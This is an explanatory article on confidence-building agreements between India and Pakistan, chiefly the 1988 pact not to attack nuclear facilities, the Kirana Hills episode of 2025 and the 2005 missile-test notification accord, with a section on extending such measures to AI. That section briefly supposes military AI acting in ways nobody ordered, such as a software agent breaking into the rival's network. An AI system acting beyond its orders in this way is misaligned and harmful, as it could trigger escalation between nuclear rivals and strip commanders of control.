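# Confidence-building agreements between regional nuclear rivals and their adaptation to AI

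## Confidence-building measures and the India–Pakistan rivalry

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed step, such as sharing information or giving notice, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its arsenal. India and Pakistan have a small set of CBMs. They have promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, they announce ballistic missile tests in advance, they maintain permanent hotlines between named offices, and they have agreed to report nuclear accidents. The two countries have fought four wars since independence in 1947, and both have had openly declared nuclear weapons since 1998, so these measures have been under strain for most of the time they have existed. Diplomats and researchers have recently begun to ask whether similar arrangements could cover artificial intelligence.

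### What the term covers

Governments used confidence-building measures before the term existed. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on conduct at sea and on notice of naval exercises. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states voluntarily agreed to notify one another of major military activities and to exchange information and observers. Ioana Puscas (2024) traces this history in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, and writes that such measures work by correcting inaccurate perceptions and preventing misunderstandings.

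Short distances explain much of the need for confidence-building measures in South Asia. Pakistan's six largest cities lie within 110 miles of the border, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *India-Pakistan Conflict in Spring 2025* (2025), and a ballistic missile covers that distance in a few minutes. An officer who sees an unexplained launch on radar has about that long to decide whether it is a test. The decision is much easier if the other side shared the launch window some days earlier.

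Arms control, unlike confidence-building, caps or bans weapons, as the 1987 US–Soviet treaty did when it abolished ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. India and Pakistan have no such agreement, and either may build as many warheads as it likes. They also have almost no verification, which means checking by inspection, sensors or other evidence that a party does what it promised. Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), a policy memo, assesses four nuclear measures against nine criteria and finds no monitoring mechanism in any of the three where one would make sense (the fourth, a hotline, needs none). Neither country can send inspectors to see whether the other's list of nuclear facilities is complete.

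The term is used more loosely than these definitions suggest. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) includes verification missions, surveillance flights and even restrictions on the number of weapons in use in its catalogue, *Military confidence building measures*. By that standard, much of arms control would count as confidence building. The narrower sense suits India and Pakistan better, because none of their agreements on nuclear weapons limits the weapons or allows anyone to inspect them. Diplomats have long worried that easy steps will replace harder ones. The United Nations' *Regional disarmament and confidence- and security-building measures* records a general view that such measures "should not be a substitute or a precondition for disarmament steps".

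Specialists also divide the measures into negative and positive ones. A negative measure is a promise to refrain from something, such as attacking a reactor. A positive measure commits the two sides to do something together, such as run the bus service between Delhi and Lahore that they agreed in 1999. The categories overlap, since the agreement on nuclear facilities also requires each government to send the other a list of its facilities every January. Promises of restraint and advance notices guard against accidents and misreading, but they do little to stop a government that has decided to strike, as one did in both the 2019 and 2025 crises.

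### The rivalry from 1971 to 2025

Pakistan lost the war of December 1971 and its eastern half, which became Bangladesh. The agreement India and Pakistan signed at Shimla in 1972 established the Line of Control, the military line that divides Kashmir between them. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. Pakistan was already working on a bomb and intensified its efforts after the test.

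In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held an exercise called Brasstacks, among its largest ever, in the desert near the Pakistani border. Pakistani commanders could not tell whether it was cover for an invasion and moved their armoured reserves forward. India reinforced in turn, and the troops withdrew only after talks in early 1987. Historians still argue about what India's army chief intended, but advocates of CBMs came to treat Brasstacks as the standard case of two armies drifting towards war over an exercise. At the end of 1988 the two governments signed their agreement on nuclear facilities.

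India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February their prime ministers met at Lahore, where the two sides signed a memorandum listing the measures they would pursue to reduce nuclear risk. Within months their armies were fighting near Kargil, where Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, and work on the memorandum stalled. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the two armies stood mobilised along the border for much of 2002.

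A thaw followed, with a ceasefire along the Line of Control in 2003 and broad official talks from 2004, which produced two further nuclear agreements. The thaw weakened in 2008, when militants from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan, killed some 160 people in Mumbai, an attack that The Soufan Center (2025) calls a turning point. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama in Kashmir. India bombed a site inside Pakistan, and Pakistan's air force struck back the next day and shot down an Indian jet. No nuclear-armed state had previously used air power on another's territory. India largely broke off bilateral engagement after Pulwama, and in August it altered Kashmir's constitutional status, a change Pakistan regards as unlawful.

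The worst of the recent crises began on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. On 7 May India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure, including two in cities in the Pakistani heartland. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft the same day. It claims six, but the political scientist Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) finds evidence for up to four. The two sides exchanged drone, missile and artillery fire until 10 May, when their armies' operations chiefs agreed to a ceasefire by phone after heavy American diplomacy.

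According to Clary, the 2025 conflict was the first in which India used cruise missiles against Pakistan, Pakistan used conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India, and the two fought each other with drones. *India-Pakistan* (2025), by the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group, puts the dead at around 70, while Clary says only that the total appears to be below 200. More people died in the Kargil war, but the 2025 conflict reached further, with missiles landing deep in each country.

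Each government chose its strikes, so little of this was the kind of accident that CBMs exist to prevent, but misreading still played a part. Clary concludes that both sides tried to calibrate escalation, but that each was sometimes surprised by the other's choices and probably saw escalation in some moves that the other thought proportionate. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), which draws on 30 conversations with experts and with former diplomats and officers from the two countries, similarly reports very different interpretations of the crisis from its outset.

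### The agreements and their status

Bracketed years in the last column date the assessments. Most come from the Stimson Center's memo or from Dawn's *Indo-Pak CBMs* (2024), a review by a former Pakistani foreign secretary. Both predate the 2025 fighting.

| Date | Measure | Content | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Military hotline | Link between the Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs) of the two armies | Working; carried the ceasefire call of May 2025 |
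| 1988 | Non-attack agreement | No attacks on nuclear facilities; yearly exchange of their coordinates | Exchange kept up every year; the 33rd took place on 1 January 2024 |
| 1991 | Notice of exercises | Advance notice of major exercises and troop movements | Observed (2024) |
| 1991 | Airspace agreement | Military aircraft stay clear of the other side's airspace | Largely respected (2024); drones and missiles crossed in May 2025 |
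| 1999 | Lahore memorandum | List of nuclear risk measures to pursue | Partly carried out; no mechanism to review it (2024) |
| 2003 | Line of Control ceasefire | No firing across the line | Reaffirmed in 2021, broken in spring 2025; truce since 10 May 2025 |
| 2004 | Foreign secretaries' hotline | Link between the two senior career diplomats | Not used in any crisis (2024) |
| 2005 | Notice of missile tests | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile flight tests | Usually observed, with disputes over short-range missiles (2024) |
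| 2007 | Accidents agreement | Immediate notice of a nuclear weapons accident that risks fallout or nuclear war | Operational but untested (2024) |
| 1999–2008 | Buses, trains and Kashmir trade | Civilian travel and commerce across the border and the Line of Control | Suspended or not running (2024) |

The Stimson Center dates the foreign secretaries' hotline to 2004, when the governments announced it, while Dawn dates it to 2007. The sources agree that the line has done nothing in a crisis.

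The last column shows that most of the measures that link armies or require one side to notify the other still ran in 2024, while those that carried passengers and goods had stopped. This may be partly because a government can halt a bus to show anger without any military disadvantage, whereas an unannounced missile test endangers its own side too. The surviving measures are still legally fragile. Either government could stop sending its list or its notices at any time and, according to the Stimson Center's memo, would face few consequences.

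### Relations in late 2026

No formal dialogue is under way. On 21 November 2026 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that restarting it "depends on New Delhi", as The Express Tribune's *Dar puts onus of talks on India* (2026) reported. Outlook India's *What India's Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) describes an Indian policy that stresses deterrence and confines any future talks to terrorism and the part of Kashmir that Pakistan holds. Those terms would exclude nuclear risk, and the two governments had in any case held no expert talks on nuclear measures since December 2012. Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, wrote in The Straits Times' *India-Pakistan ties* (2026) that the relationship is "perhaps colder than at almost any point since 1947".

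Several non-nuclear arrangements remain suspended. The day after the Pahalgam attack, India placed the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers on which most Pakistani farming relies, "in abeyance". Dar objects that no party may suspend a treaty by itself, and he cites a Court of Arbitration ruling that the treaty is still valid. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft in April 2025, and India closed its own to Pakistani aircraft a week later (Prokerala, *Pakistan extends airspace ban on Indian aircraft until November 24*, 2026). Pakistan has since extended its ban to 24 December 2026 (Zulqernain, *18 months on, Pak extends airspace ban on Indian aircraft*, 2026). The Indus treaty had survived three wars before its suspension, so the nuclear measures' long survival under pressure does not guarantee that they will last.

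Some contact has continued. Serving officials joined unofficial talks on crisis communication in Colombo in June (Yousaf, 2026, *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*). In November a Pakistani minister visited Delhi for the first time since the conflict, but the visit is weaker evidence of renewed contact than it seems. He came for a forum of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body whose host must by custom invite every member, and India had addressed its invitation to a different minister (Rana, 2026, *Culture comes to the security club*).

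### Why AI raises the question now

Armed forces increasingly depend on the data centres and chip clusters that train and run AI systems, which makes these sites tempting targets early in a war. Militaries are also putting AI into drones, so that they can navigate or track a target after losing their radio link, and into software that sorts surveillance images and proposes targets. India and Pakistan adopt new weapons quickly. Clary notes for the Stimson Center that several of the systems they used in 2025 were ones neither had owned in 2019. AI systems can also fail or act in ways nobody ordered. If a drone strays across the Line of Control, or a software agent breaks into a network on the other side, the country affected has to guess whether the other government intended it. The two countries have already faced this problem without AI, in March 2022, when an Indian cruise missile flew into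 Pakistan by mistake and India's foreign secretary did not call his counterpart.

India and Pakistan have no publicly known agreement with each other on computing sites, military AI or AI-related incidents. When Puscas surveyed wider diplomacy in 2024, she found growing support for confidence-building measures on AI, including from states that disagree about whether to ban autonomous weapons, but no advanced multilateral discussion of what the measures would contain or whom they would involve. Her list of possible measures was tentative and meant to start that discussion. Pakistan had already argued, in a 2023 proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons, that confidence-building measures complement legally binding rules and cannot replace them. An AI measure without such rules would fit poorly with that argument, although Pakistan has exchanged nuclear lists with India for decades without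 any treaty that limits the weapons themselves.

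## The 1988 agreement not to attack nuclear facilities

India and Pakistan signed their non-attack agreement in Islamabad on 31 December 1988. Its full title is the Agreement on the Prohibition of Attack against Nuclear Installations and Facilities, and it also requires them to exchange lists of those sites every year. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) calls it the oldest nuclear arms control agreement between the two countries. It is about two pages long, and most of the disputes about it concern matters it leaves out.

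### The three articles

Article I requires each side to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear facility in the other country, and from encouraging or taking part in such an action "directly or indirectly" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, 1988). The ban on indirect participation matters because Pakistan had feared in the early 1980s that India might help Israel bomb its uranium enrichment plant. Under this wording, India would break the agreement by lending Israel an airfield for such an attack, even if no Indian aircraft took part.

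The ban applies in war as well as in peace, and it has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure. Its main limit is that it covers only actions "aimed at" destroying or damaging nuclear facilities. The Indian cruise missile that strayed into Pakistan in 2022 could in principle have hit a reactor and caused a catastrophe. On a plain reading, such an accident would not have broken Article I.

The article defines a nuclear facility broadly, covering power and research reactors and plants that make fuel, enrich uranium, separate isotopes or reprocess spent fuel. It also covers any other place that holds nuclear fuel or materials "in any form", and any establishment storing "significant quantities" of radioactive material, though the drafters gave no figure. A warhead storage site would seem to qualify, since warheads contain nuclear material, but the word "weapon" does not appear in the agreement.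 Neither government admitted to having nuclear weapons in 1988. Mehmood reports a theory that the phrase "installations and facilities" was meant to get around this difficulty by using "installations" for military sites and "facilities" for civilian ones. Others think the two words mean the same thing, or that an "installation" is a larger area containing several facilities.

Article II requires each government to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its facilities every 1 January "and whenever there is any change". Article III made the agreement subject to ratification, which took two years. Both governments say it entered into force on 27 January 1991. However, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' copy dates the exchange of ratification documents to December 1990, and NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, a summary by an American nuclear security organisation, gives 1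 January 1991 as the date of entry into force. The official date was too late for that year's exchange, and the governments first exchanged lists on 1 January 1992.

### Origins, 1981–88

In June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi research reactor. Pakistan had an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad and within easy reach of Indian aircraft. In the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time*, Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, and Ruhee Neog, who directs an Indian research institute, trace Pakistan's wish for an agreement to the Osirak raid.

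Between 1982 and 1985, according to Mehmood, Pakistan received several intelligence reports that India might bomb its nuclear sites, either alone or with help from Israel or from the Soviet forces then in Afghanistan. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's senior nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart, Raja Ramanna, that Pakistan would answer an attack on its plants near Islamabad by striking the nuclear facilities in Bombay (now Mumbai). In 1984, after reports of a joint Indian–Israeli plan against Kahuta, Pakistan openly deployed its new American F-16s, and American satellites detected them. Indian officials feared that Pakistan might use the jets against India's nuclear sites.

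Pakistan's president, General Zia-ul-Haq, offered India a broad no-war pact, but the offer produced no agreement. Rajiv Gandhi, who became India's prime minister in 1984, then proposed a much narrower agreement. On 17 December 1985, he and Zia announced at a joint press conference that neither country would attack the other's nuclear facilities. India's foreign minister told parliament that the purpose was to reassure Pakistan.

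Officials then turned the promise into a treaty over three rounds of talks between 1986 and 1988. They agreed on most of the draft in the first two. The main obstacle was Pakistan's proposed clause on regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India thought the clause unnecessary because the two governments would already be exchanging lists every year, and suspected that Pakistan would use it to bring in mutual inspections, which Pakistan had long proposed. Pakistani negotiators denied this but gave up the clause to finish the draft. The agreement has never had a forum for questions or complaints.

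The Brasstacks exercise of 1986–87 took place during these talks and revived Pakistani fears of an attack on nuclear sites. Akhtar and Neog find clear evidence that serious consideration of an agreement began much earlier, though they think Brasstacks may have added political momentum. Other accounts sometimes treat the exercise as the cause of the agreement. The United States also encouraged the talks. A National Security Council paper from the autumn of 1986, which Mehmood quotes, describes a hope of making the Gandhi–Zia promise permanent and adding a deal against making, testing or transferring nuclear weapons.

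Benazir Bhutto became Pakistan's prime minister after the 1988 elections and invited Gandhi to Islamabad. The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement during his visit. The agreement brought both governments some credit abroad, and Mehmood thinks it helped them avoid American non-proliferation sanctions through 1989.

Historians disagree about what India wanted. On one account, India had concluded that it could not destroy Pakistan's programme without being struck in return, and it chose to tolerate a Pakistani bomb because that would make its own easier to justify. Mehmood rejects this and cites Indian ministers, who told parliament that the agreement was a first step towards normal relations and did not change India's nuclear policy. But ministers would probably not have admitted the other motive in parliament, so their statements do not disprove it. Hopes for better relations did not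 last long. By the second half of 1989 an uprising had begun in Kashmir, and the search for common ground on nuclear weapons faded.

### The exchange on 1 January

At noon on 1 January 2012, an official at India's foreign ministry in New Delhi gave a Pakistani diplomat a list of India's nuclear facilities. An official in Islamabad gave an Indian diplomat Pakistan's list at 11.30, according to *Pakistan and India exchange lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2012), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Pakistan's time is half an hour behind India's, so the handovers were simultaneous. This timing prevents either government from waiting to see the other's list before it settles its own.

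The procedure was the same on 1 January 2026, according to a statement from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Each foreign ministry gave its list to a representative of the other country's high commission (an embassy between Commonwealth countries). It was the 35th consecutive exchange, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), a report by India's state broadcaster. Husain's *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets* (2026) quotes the same count from the Indian foreign ministry's statement.

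The two governments have exchanged lists every year since 1992, even in very bad years. They did so on 1 January 2002, when their armies were mobilising along the border, and again less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025. Mehmood argues that the exchange is most useful at such times, because each government can see from it that the other still accepts one limit on how they might fight. Both governments also announce the exchange, which he thinks helps them restrain the more aggressive part of their own public.

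India and Pakistan do not publish the lists. Only the 1999 pair has become available, in a collection of diplomatic documents, and Mehmood uses it to estimate the precision of the coordinates. The 1999 lists give coordinates only to the nearest minute, which is about 2 kilometres on the ground, so rounding alone can introduce an error of about 1 kilometre. The stated point may itself lie 2 to 5 kilometres from the site. Adding the two errors gives a circle with a radius of 3 to 6 kilometres, which at its largest covers about 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the lists gave only the position of a nearby town.

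Mehmood offers this in answer to Julian Spencer-Churchill, a political scientist who argues that the lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. Nobody could aim a missile at a bunker using a location that is off by several kilometres, and a government can leave its most secret sites off the list. The reply is convincing if the 1999 lists are typical, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

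The coarse coordinates that make the lists useless for attack also make them less useful for preventing accidents. Mehmood presumes, without direct evidence, that both armed forces enter the listed points into their missiles, guns and aircraft as places to avoid. If they do, a site that could be anywhere within 113 square kilometres requires a very large area of avoidance. In a crowded region, that area may include an airfield or army base that the other side wants to strike.

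### Missing rules and disputes over the lists

The agreement has no inspections and sets no penalty for a breach or a false list. Mehmood collects other questions the agreement leaves open, such as whether a site missing from the list is a legitimate target and whether a reactor still under construction counts as a facility. The second omission is odd because the agreement grew out of the bombing of an unfinished reactor.

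Doubts about whether the lists were complete began with the first exchange. On 8 January 1992, a news agency report cited unnamed Pakistani officials as saying that India's list omitted some important sites. Neither government confirmed the report. NTI says that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, while Mehmood finds that neither government has ever publicly accused the other of breaking Article II. Both can be true if officials raised their doubts privately or anonymously.

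Mehmood goes further and argues that an incomplete list would not violate the agreement at all, because Article II does not say that the list must contain every site and so lets each government decide which to declare. This reading is doubtful. Article II refers to "its nuclear installations and facilities" without qualification, and Article I defines those words broadly. Pakistan's statement of January 2026 also describes a duty to declare the facilities "falling within its definition". The more natural conclusion is that a government that hides an enrichment plant is in breach, but that the other side cannot prove it and perhaps has little wish to, since it may be hiding something too.

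Article I protects "any" nuclear facility in the other country, so the ban does not seem to depend on the list. But an air force cannot deliberately avoid a site it does not know about, so a facility left off the list stays secret but loses some protection from accidental attack.

It is also unclear whether the lists cover only civilian sites. NTI describes them as lists of civilian facilities, but Mehmood writes that the governments declare sites without distinguishing between peaceful and military uses. The definition in Article I supports Mehmood because it includes enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can serve both purposes.

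The public record contains no confirmed attack by either country on the other's nuclear facilities, but it does contain two alleged threats. The first dates from January 1990, after the agreement was signed but before it was in force. Pakistan's foreign minister, Yaqub Khan, supposedly told his Indian counterpart, I. K. Gujral, that Pakistan might strike the nuclear facilities in Bombay if India invaded. Khan denied it, and Gujral mentions no such threat in his memoirs. The second came on 28 May 1998, hours before Pakistan's first nuclear tests. Pakistan's foreign ministry summoned the Indian high commissioner, cited intelligence of a joint Indian and Israeli attack, and warned him of the consequences. India replied that it stood by its treaty obligations, including the non-attack agreement. Pakistan was still not persuaded that its sites were safe after seven years with the agreement in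 force, though the agreement gave India a ready answer to the accusation.

### Other legal protections for nuclear sites

The general laws of war alone would have given little special protection to most of the sites the two governments worried about. The main rule is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, "even where these objects are military objectives", if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe losses among civilians. A power station can lose this protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

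Article 56 does not cover research reactors or enrichment plants, so it would not have protected Osirak, Kahuta or the Iranian enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Mehmood adds that a government at war will be tempted to exaggerate a power station's military value to claim that the exception applies. Neither India nor Pakistan had ratified the protocol when they signed their own agreement. But the protocol urges states to conclude further agreements to protect such places, and Akhtar and Neog point out that India and Pakistan later did so.

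Diplomats also tried to write a global ban on attacking nuclear facilities in the 1980s. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, reportedly compiled draft provisions early in the decade. In 1987 the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, passed a resolution on the urgency of an agreement. Neither effort produced a treaty. The nearest equivalent is the 1996 Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Its parties promise to do nothing meant to bring about an armed attack on nuclear installations in the zone, whatever the weapons used, and not to help or urge others to do so.

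| | Non-attack agreement (1988) | Additional Protocol I, Article 56 (1977) | Treaty of Pelindaba (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | India and Pakistan | Open to all states | African states |
| Nuclear sites covered | Reactors, fuel-cycle plants, and other sites with nuclear or significant radioactive material | Power stations only | Reactors, fuel-cycle plants, and other sites with nuclear or significant radioactive material |
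| Forbidden act | Any action aimed at damage or destruction | Attack that may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses | Any action aimed at an armed attack |
| Exception for military use | None | Yes | None |
| Yearly exchange of locations | Yes | No | No |

The India–Pakistan ban is the broadest of the three in one respect, because it covers sabotage as well as armed attack. It is also the only one that binds just two states, each of which has the means and at times the motive to attack the other. Akhtar and Neog see an advantage in its similarity to wider international rules, since a government that broke the agreement would offend other states as well as its rival. Those wider rules have a poor recent record. In early 2022 Russian forces attacked the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, in what Akhtar and Neog describe as the first direct military attack on a working nuclear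 power station.

### Kirana Hills, May 2025

The fighting of May 2025 put the agreement under more strain than any earlier crisis. When India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, Pakistan declared it had the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. It does not appear to have suspended this one. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reported that the agreement had held through the clashes of 7–10 May. The two countries exchanged lists as usual the next January.

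Posts on social media, however, said that Indian forces had bombed Kirana Hills, a range about 10 kilometres north of the Pakistani city of Sargodha. Pakistan reportedly stores nuclear missiles there (The Express Tribune, *IAEA refutes Indian media reports of radiation leak in Pakistan*, 2025). An image of a "confidential" Pakistani memo that appeared to confirm a radiation leak just after midnight on 11 May then spread online. Malashenko (2025), in *'Confidential' Memo Does NOT Prove Radiation Leak In Northern Pakistan*, found inconsistencies and spelling mistakes in the memo and concluded that it was probably a forgery.

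Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, denied that India had hit the hills. On 15 May an IAEA spokesperson said that, on the information available to the agency, there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan" (The Week, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan*, 2025). This settled the question of a leak but did not address whether a weapon had hit the hills, which could have happened without releasing any radiation.

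Fifteen months later, on 25 August 2026, General Anil Chauhan discussed Kirana Hills at the Vivekananda International Foundation in New Delhi, an event that Brut's *Operation Sindoor* (2026) covered. He had been India's chief of defence staff during the conflict and had retired in May 2026. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor* (2026), he repeated that India had not targeted Kirana Hills but said that an Indian weapon may have struck it anyway. India had sent loitering munitions to look for Pakistani radars near Sargodha. These drones can circle for about two hours, diving into a target if they find one and coming down if they don't. "It must have come and hit one of those hills," Chauhan said, and he mentioned Pakistani media images of smoke rising from the area.

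Several headlines presented Chauhan's inference as fact, including Deccan Chronicle's *Op Sindoor Drone Hit Pak's Kirana Hills by Accident* and NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026). The NDTV report added that the weapon was probably a Harop, an Israeli design. Pakistan's Foreign Office "categorically" rejected Chauhan's account and said that no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure had been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills* (2026).

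If Chauhan is right, India still complied with Article I, because it aimed at radars. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian major general, drew the same conclusion about India's intentions in IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026). But the side under fire cannot easily judge intentions. A Pakistani officer who watched a drone explode on a hillside above a nuclear store would have known only where it landed, which is poor evidence of the intended target when a drone comes down wherever its search ends. The 1988 agreement gave Pakistan no procedure for asking and did not require India to explain. Outsiders also do not know whether Pakistan has ever declared a site at Kirana Hills. If it has, and the coordinates are as vague as those of 1999, an air force planning a raid on Sargodha, only 10 kilometres away, would have had little margin for error.

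The episode also offers some evidence of restraint. By Chauhan's account, India was willing to bomb Sargodha even after Pakistan had asked for talks, yet both he and Bharti insisted that Kirana Hills was never a target. Indian commanders evidently saw no advantage in being thought to have struck a nuclear site. It is impossible to say how far the agreement explains this, since fear of fallout and of nuclear retaliation would also have encouraged restraint.

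### Proposals to widen the agreement

India has twice proposed adding cities and economic targets to the agreement. It did so in January 1994, in one of six informal papers it sent to Pakistan, and again in October 1998, after that year's nuclear tests. Indian officials presented the idea as a humanitarian extension of the existing ban. Pakistan rejected it both times.

Mehmood attributes the refusals mainly to India's greater conventional strength. India's economy is about ten times the size of Pakistan's and its defence budget about eleven times, and Pakistan's big cities and most of its industry lie near the border. Pakistan relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation, including against cities, to deter an Indian invasion. A promise to spare cities would weaken that threat while leaving the Indian army where it was. In 1994 Pakistan therefore asked India to move its troop concentrations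 away from Pakistani cities and to withdraw its long-range artillery, missiles and deep-strike aircraft. India did not take up the proposal. Pakistan also had a diplomatic objection in 1994, because an agreement on nuclear targets would have implied accepting nuclear weapons in a region it officially wanted free of them.

NTI suggests that India's own interest may have weakened since then, because its draft nuclear doctrine relies on the threat of unacceptable damage to an attacker. Both countries can deter each other without targeting reactors, but neither could easily do so without targeting cities. Anyone who hopes to add another kind of site to the agreement, such as data centres, will have to show that the two countries can still deter each other without targeting it.

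Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy specialist, makes a different case for change in an essay for the Stimson Center. According to Mehmood, Dalton regards the agreement as largely symbolic. He thinks it made sense when both nuclear programmes were secret and vulnerable, but that deterrence now protects the sites and satellite images have made the exchange of coordinates redundant. Akhtar and Neog report that his proposals include extending the ban to other critical infrastructure, such as large dams, and sharing information about terrorist threats to the protected sites.

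Akhtar and Neog reply that the agreement has lasted because it is narrow and its goals are modest. They warn that a longer version might be too cumbersome to use or too broad to enforce. Mehmood also disputes the point about satellites. Images can miss a site that a government has buried or camouflaged, analysts can misread them, and Pakistan has limited satellite coverage of its own. More importantly, photographing a reactor does not commit a government to leave it alone.

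Dalton is more convincing about how much the record proves. A government can easily send a list once a year, especially if it can leave sites out and be vague about others, so 35 exchanges are weak evidence that the ban has ever stopped an attack. Mehmood adds that both countries spent less on air defences around nuclear sites after 1988 and kept them at lower alert, but he says only that this appears to be so and gives no figures. On the remedies, however, Akhtar and Neog's caution seems right. Adding dams would draw the agreement into the dispute over the Indus, and sharing information on terrorist threats would require cooperation on the subject that has caused most of the recent crises.

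Mehmood prefers to leave the 1988 text unchanged and add two separate measures. The first is a joint commission that would meet regularly to discuss how the agreement is working and what it covers. The Kirana Hills affair strengthens the case for a commission, because Pakistan could have raised its questions there. But the proposal resembles the contact clause that India refused in 1988, and India would probably raise the same objection about inspections. The second is a formal or informal understanding that the ban extends to disruptive cyber-attacks like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges. This should be easier to agree on, because "any action" in Article I already seems to include malware that wrecks a centrifuge, and the two governments would only have to confirm it.

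## Advance notice of missile tests and military exercises

The non-attack agreement requires India and Pakistan to send each other only one message a year. Two other agreements require each government to warn the other before a missile test or a large exercise, and a third keeps their military aircraft apart. All three address the risk that one side will mistake routine military activity for the start of an attack. Cruise missiles, like ballistic ones, arrive within minutes. India's supersonic BrahMos can reach Pakistani territory in two to five minutes, according to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, while Pakistan's slower cruise missiles take ten to fifteen minutes to reach India.

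During the 2001–02 standoff, India deployed its strike corps, the formations that would lead an offensive, in Rajasthan, and Pakistan responded in May 2002 by testing three ballistic missiles in quick succession. According to the Stimson Center's memo, the tests alarmed India and prompted a burst of diplomacy in Western capitals. Pakistan presumably meant them as a warning. Advance notice would have made clear that the launches were tests, though it would not have made them friendly.

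### The 2005 agreement on missile tests

India's Ministry of External Affairs told parliament that negotiators settled the text at expert talks in New Delhi on 5–6 August 2005. The two foreign secretaries signed it in Islamabad on 3 October, fulfilling a promise made in the Lahore memorandum of 1999. Article 1 of the ministry's signed copy, *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, covers flight tests of "any land or sea launched, surface-to-surface ballistic missile". A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts in a high arc to its target. The article sets no minimum range and applies whether or not the missile can carry a nuclear warhead.

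The testing government must give notice at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window. The notice goes through the foreign ministries and high commissions. The government must also issue the usual public warnings to pilots (NOTAMs) and to ships.

The agreement also limits where a test can take place. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the international border and the Line of Control, and the planned impact area at least 75 kilometres away. The planned flight path may not cross either line and must stay 40 kilometres from both. The 75-kilometre figure comes from the signed text, but many accounts give 70, including the Stimson Center's memo and its unsigned copy of the text, *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012).

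These distances reduce the danger of a stray missile and also make it harder to use an announced test as cover for an attack. The standard notice form has blanks for little more than the governments' names and the dates of the test window. It does not identify the missile, the launch site or the target area, but in it the government affirms that the test will respect the agreed distances. An officer who has seen the form therefore knows that a missile heading for the border is either not the announced test or a test that has gone badly wrong.

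Article 7 makes the notices confidential, so outsiders can usually follow a test only through the public warnings. In late August 2019, a few weeks after India changed Kashmir's constitutional status, Pakistan warned aircraft and ships of a coming missile test. On 29 August it announced that it had launched a Ghaznavi, a ballistic missile with a range of about 290 kilometres. The Stimson Center's memo cites the warnings as an example of the two governments' usual compliance, and they show that the procedure could continue even when relations were very bad.

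The agreement runs for five-year terms and renews automatically unless a party decides otherwise. Either side can leave on six months' written notice. On that schedule, it came up for renewal in October 2025, five months after the fighting, and neither government is known to have ended it. Article 8 requires consultations at least once a year to review how the agreement is working and consider amendments. The Stimson Center's memo wrongly lists the agreement as having no review mechanism, though that is close to true in practice because expert talks lapsed after 2012.

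### How well the two governments have kept it

The clearest disputes are over which short-range missiles the agreement covers. According to the Stimson Center's memo, both countries have failed to give notice of some tests of short-range ballistic missiles, though accounts conflict. The agreement does not exempt these missiles, but it also does not define a ballistic missile, so a government might argue that a guided rocket with a range of about 100 kilometres is artillery.

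India also tested a submarine-launched ballistic missile in 2016 without telling Pakistan, which caused resentment there. The memo treats this as a failure to comply. Pakistan had good reason to expect notice, since the agreement expressly includes missiles launched at sea, though a lawyer could argue that a missile fired from under water is not "surface-to-surface".

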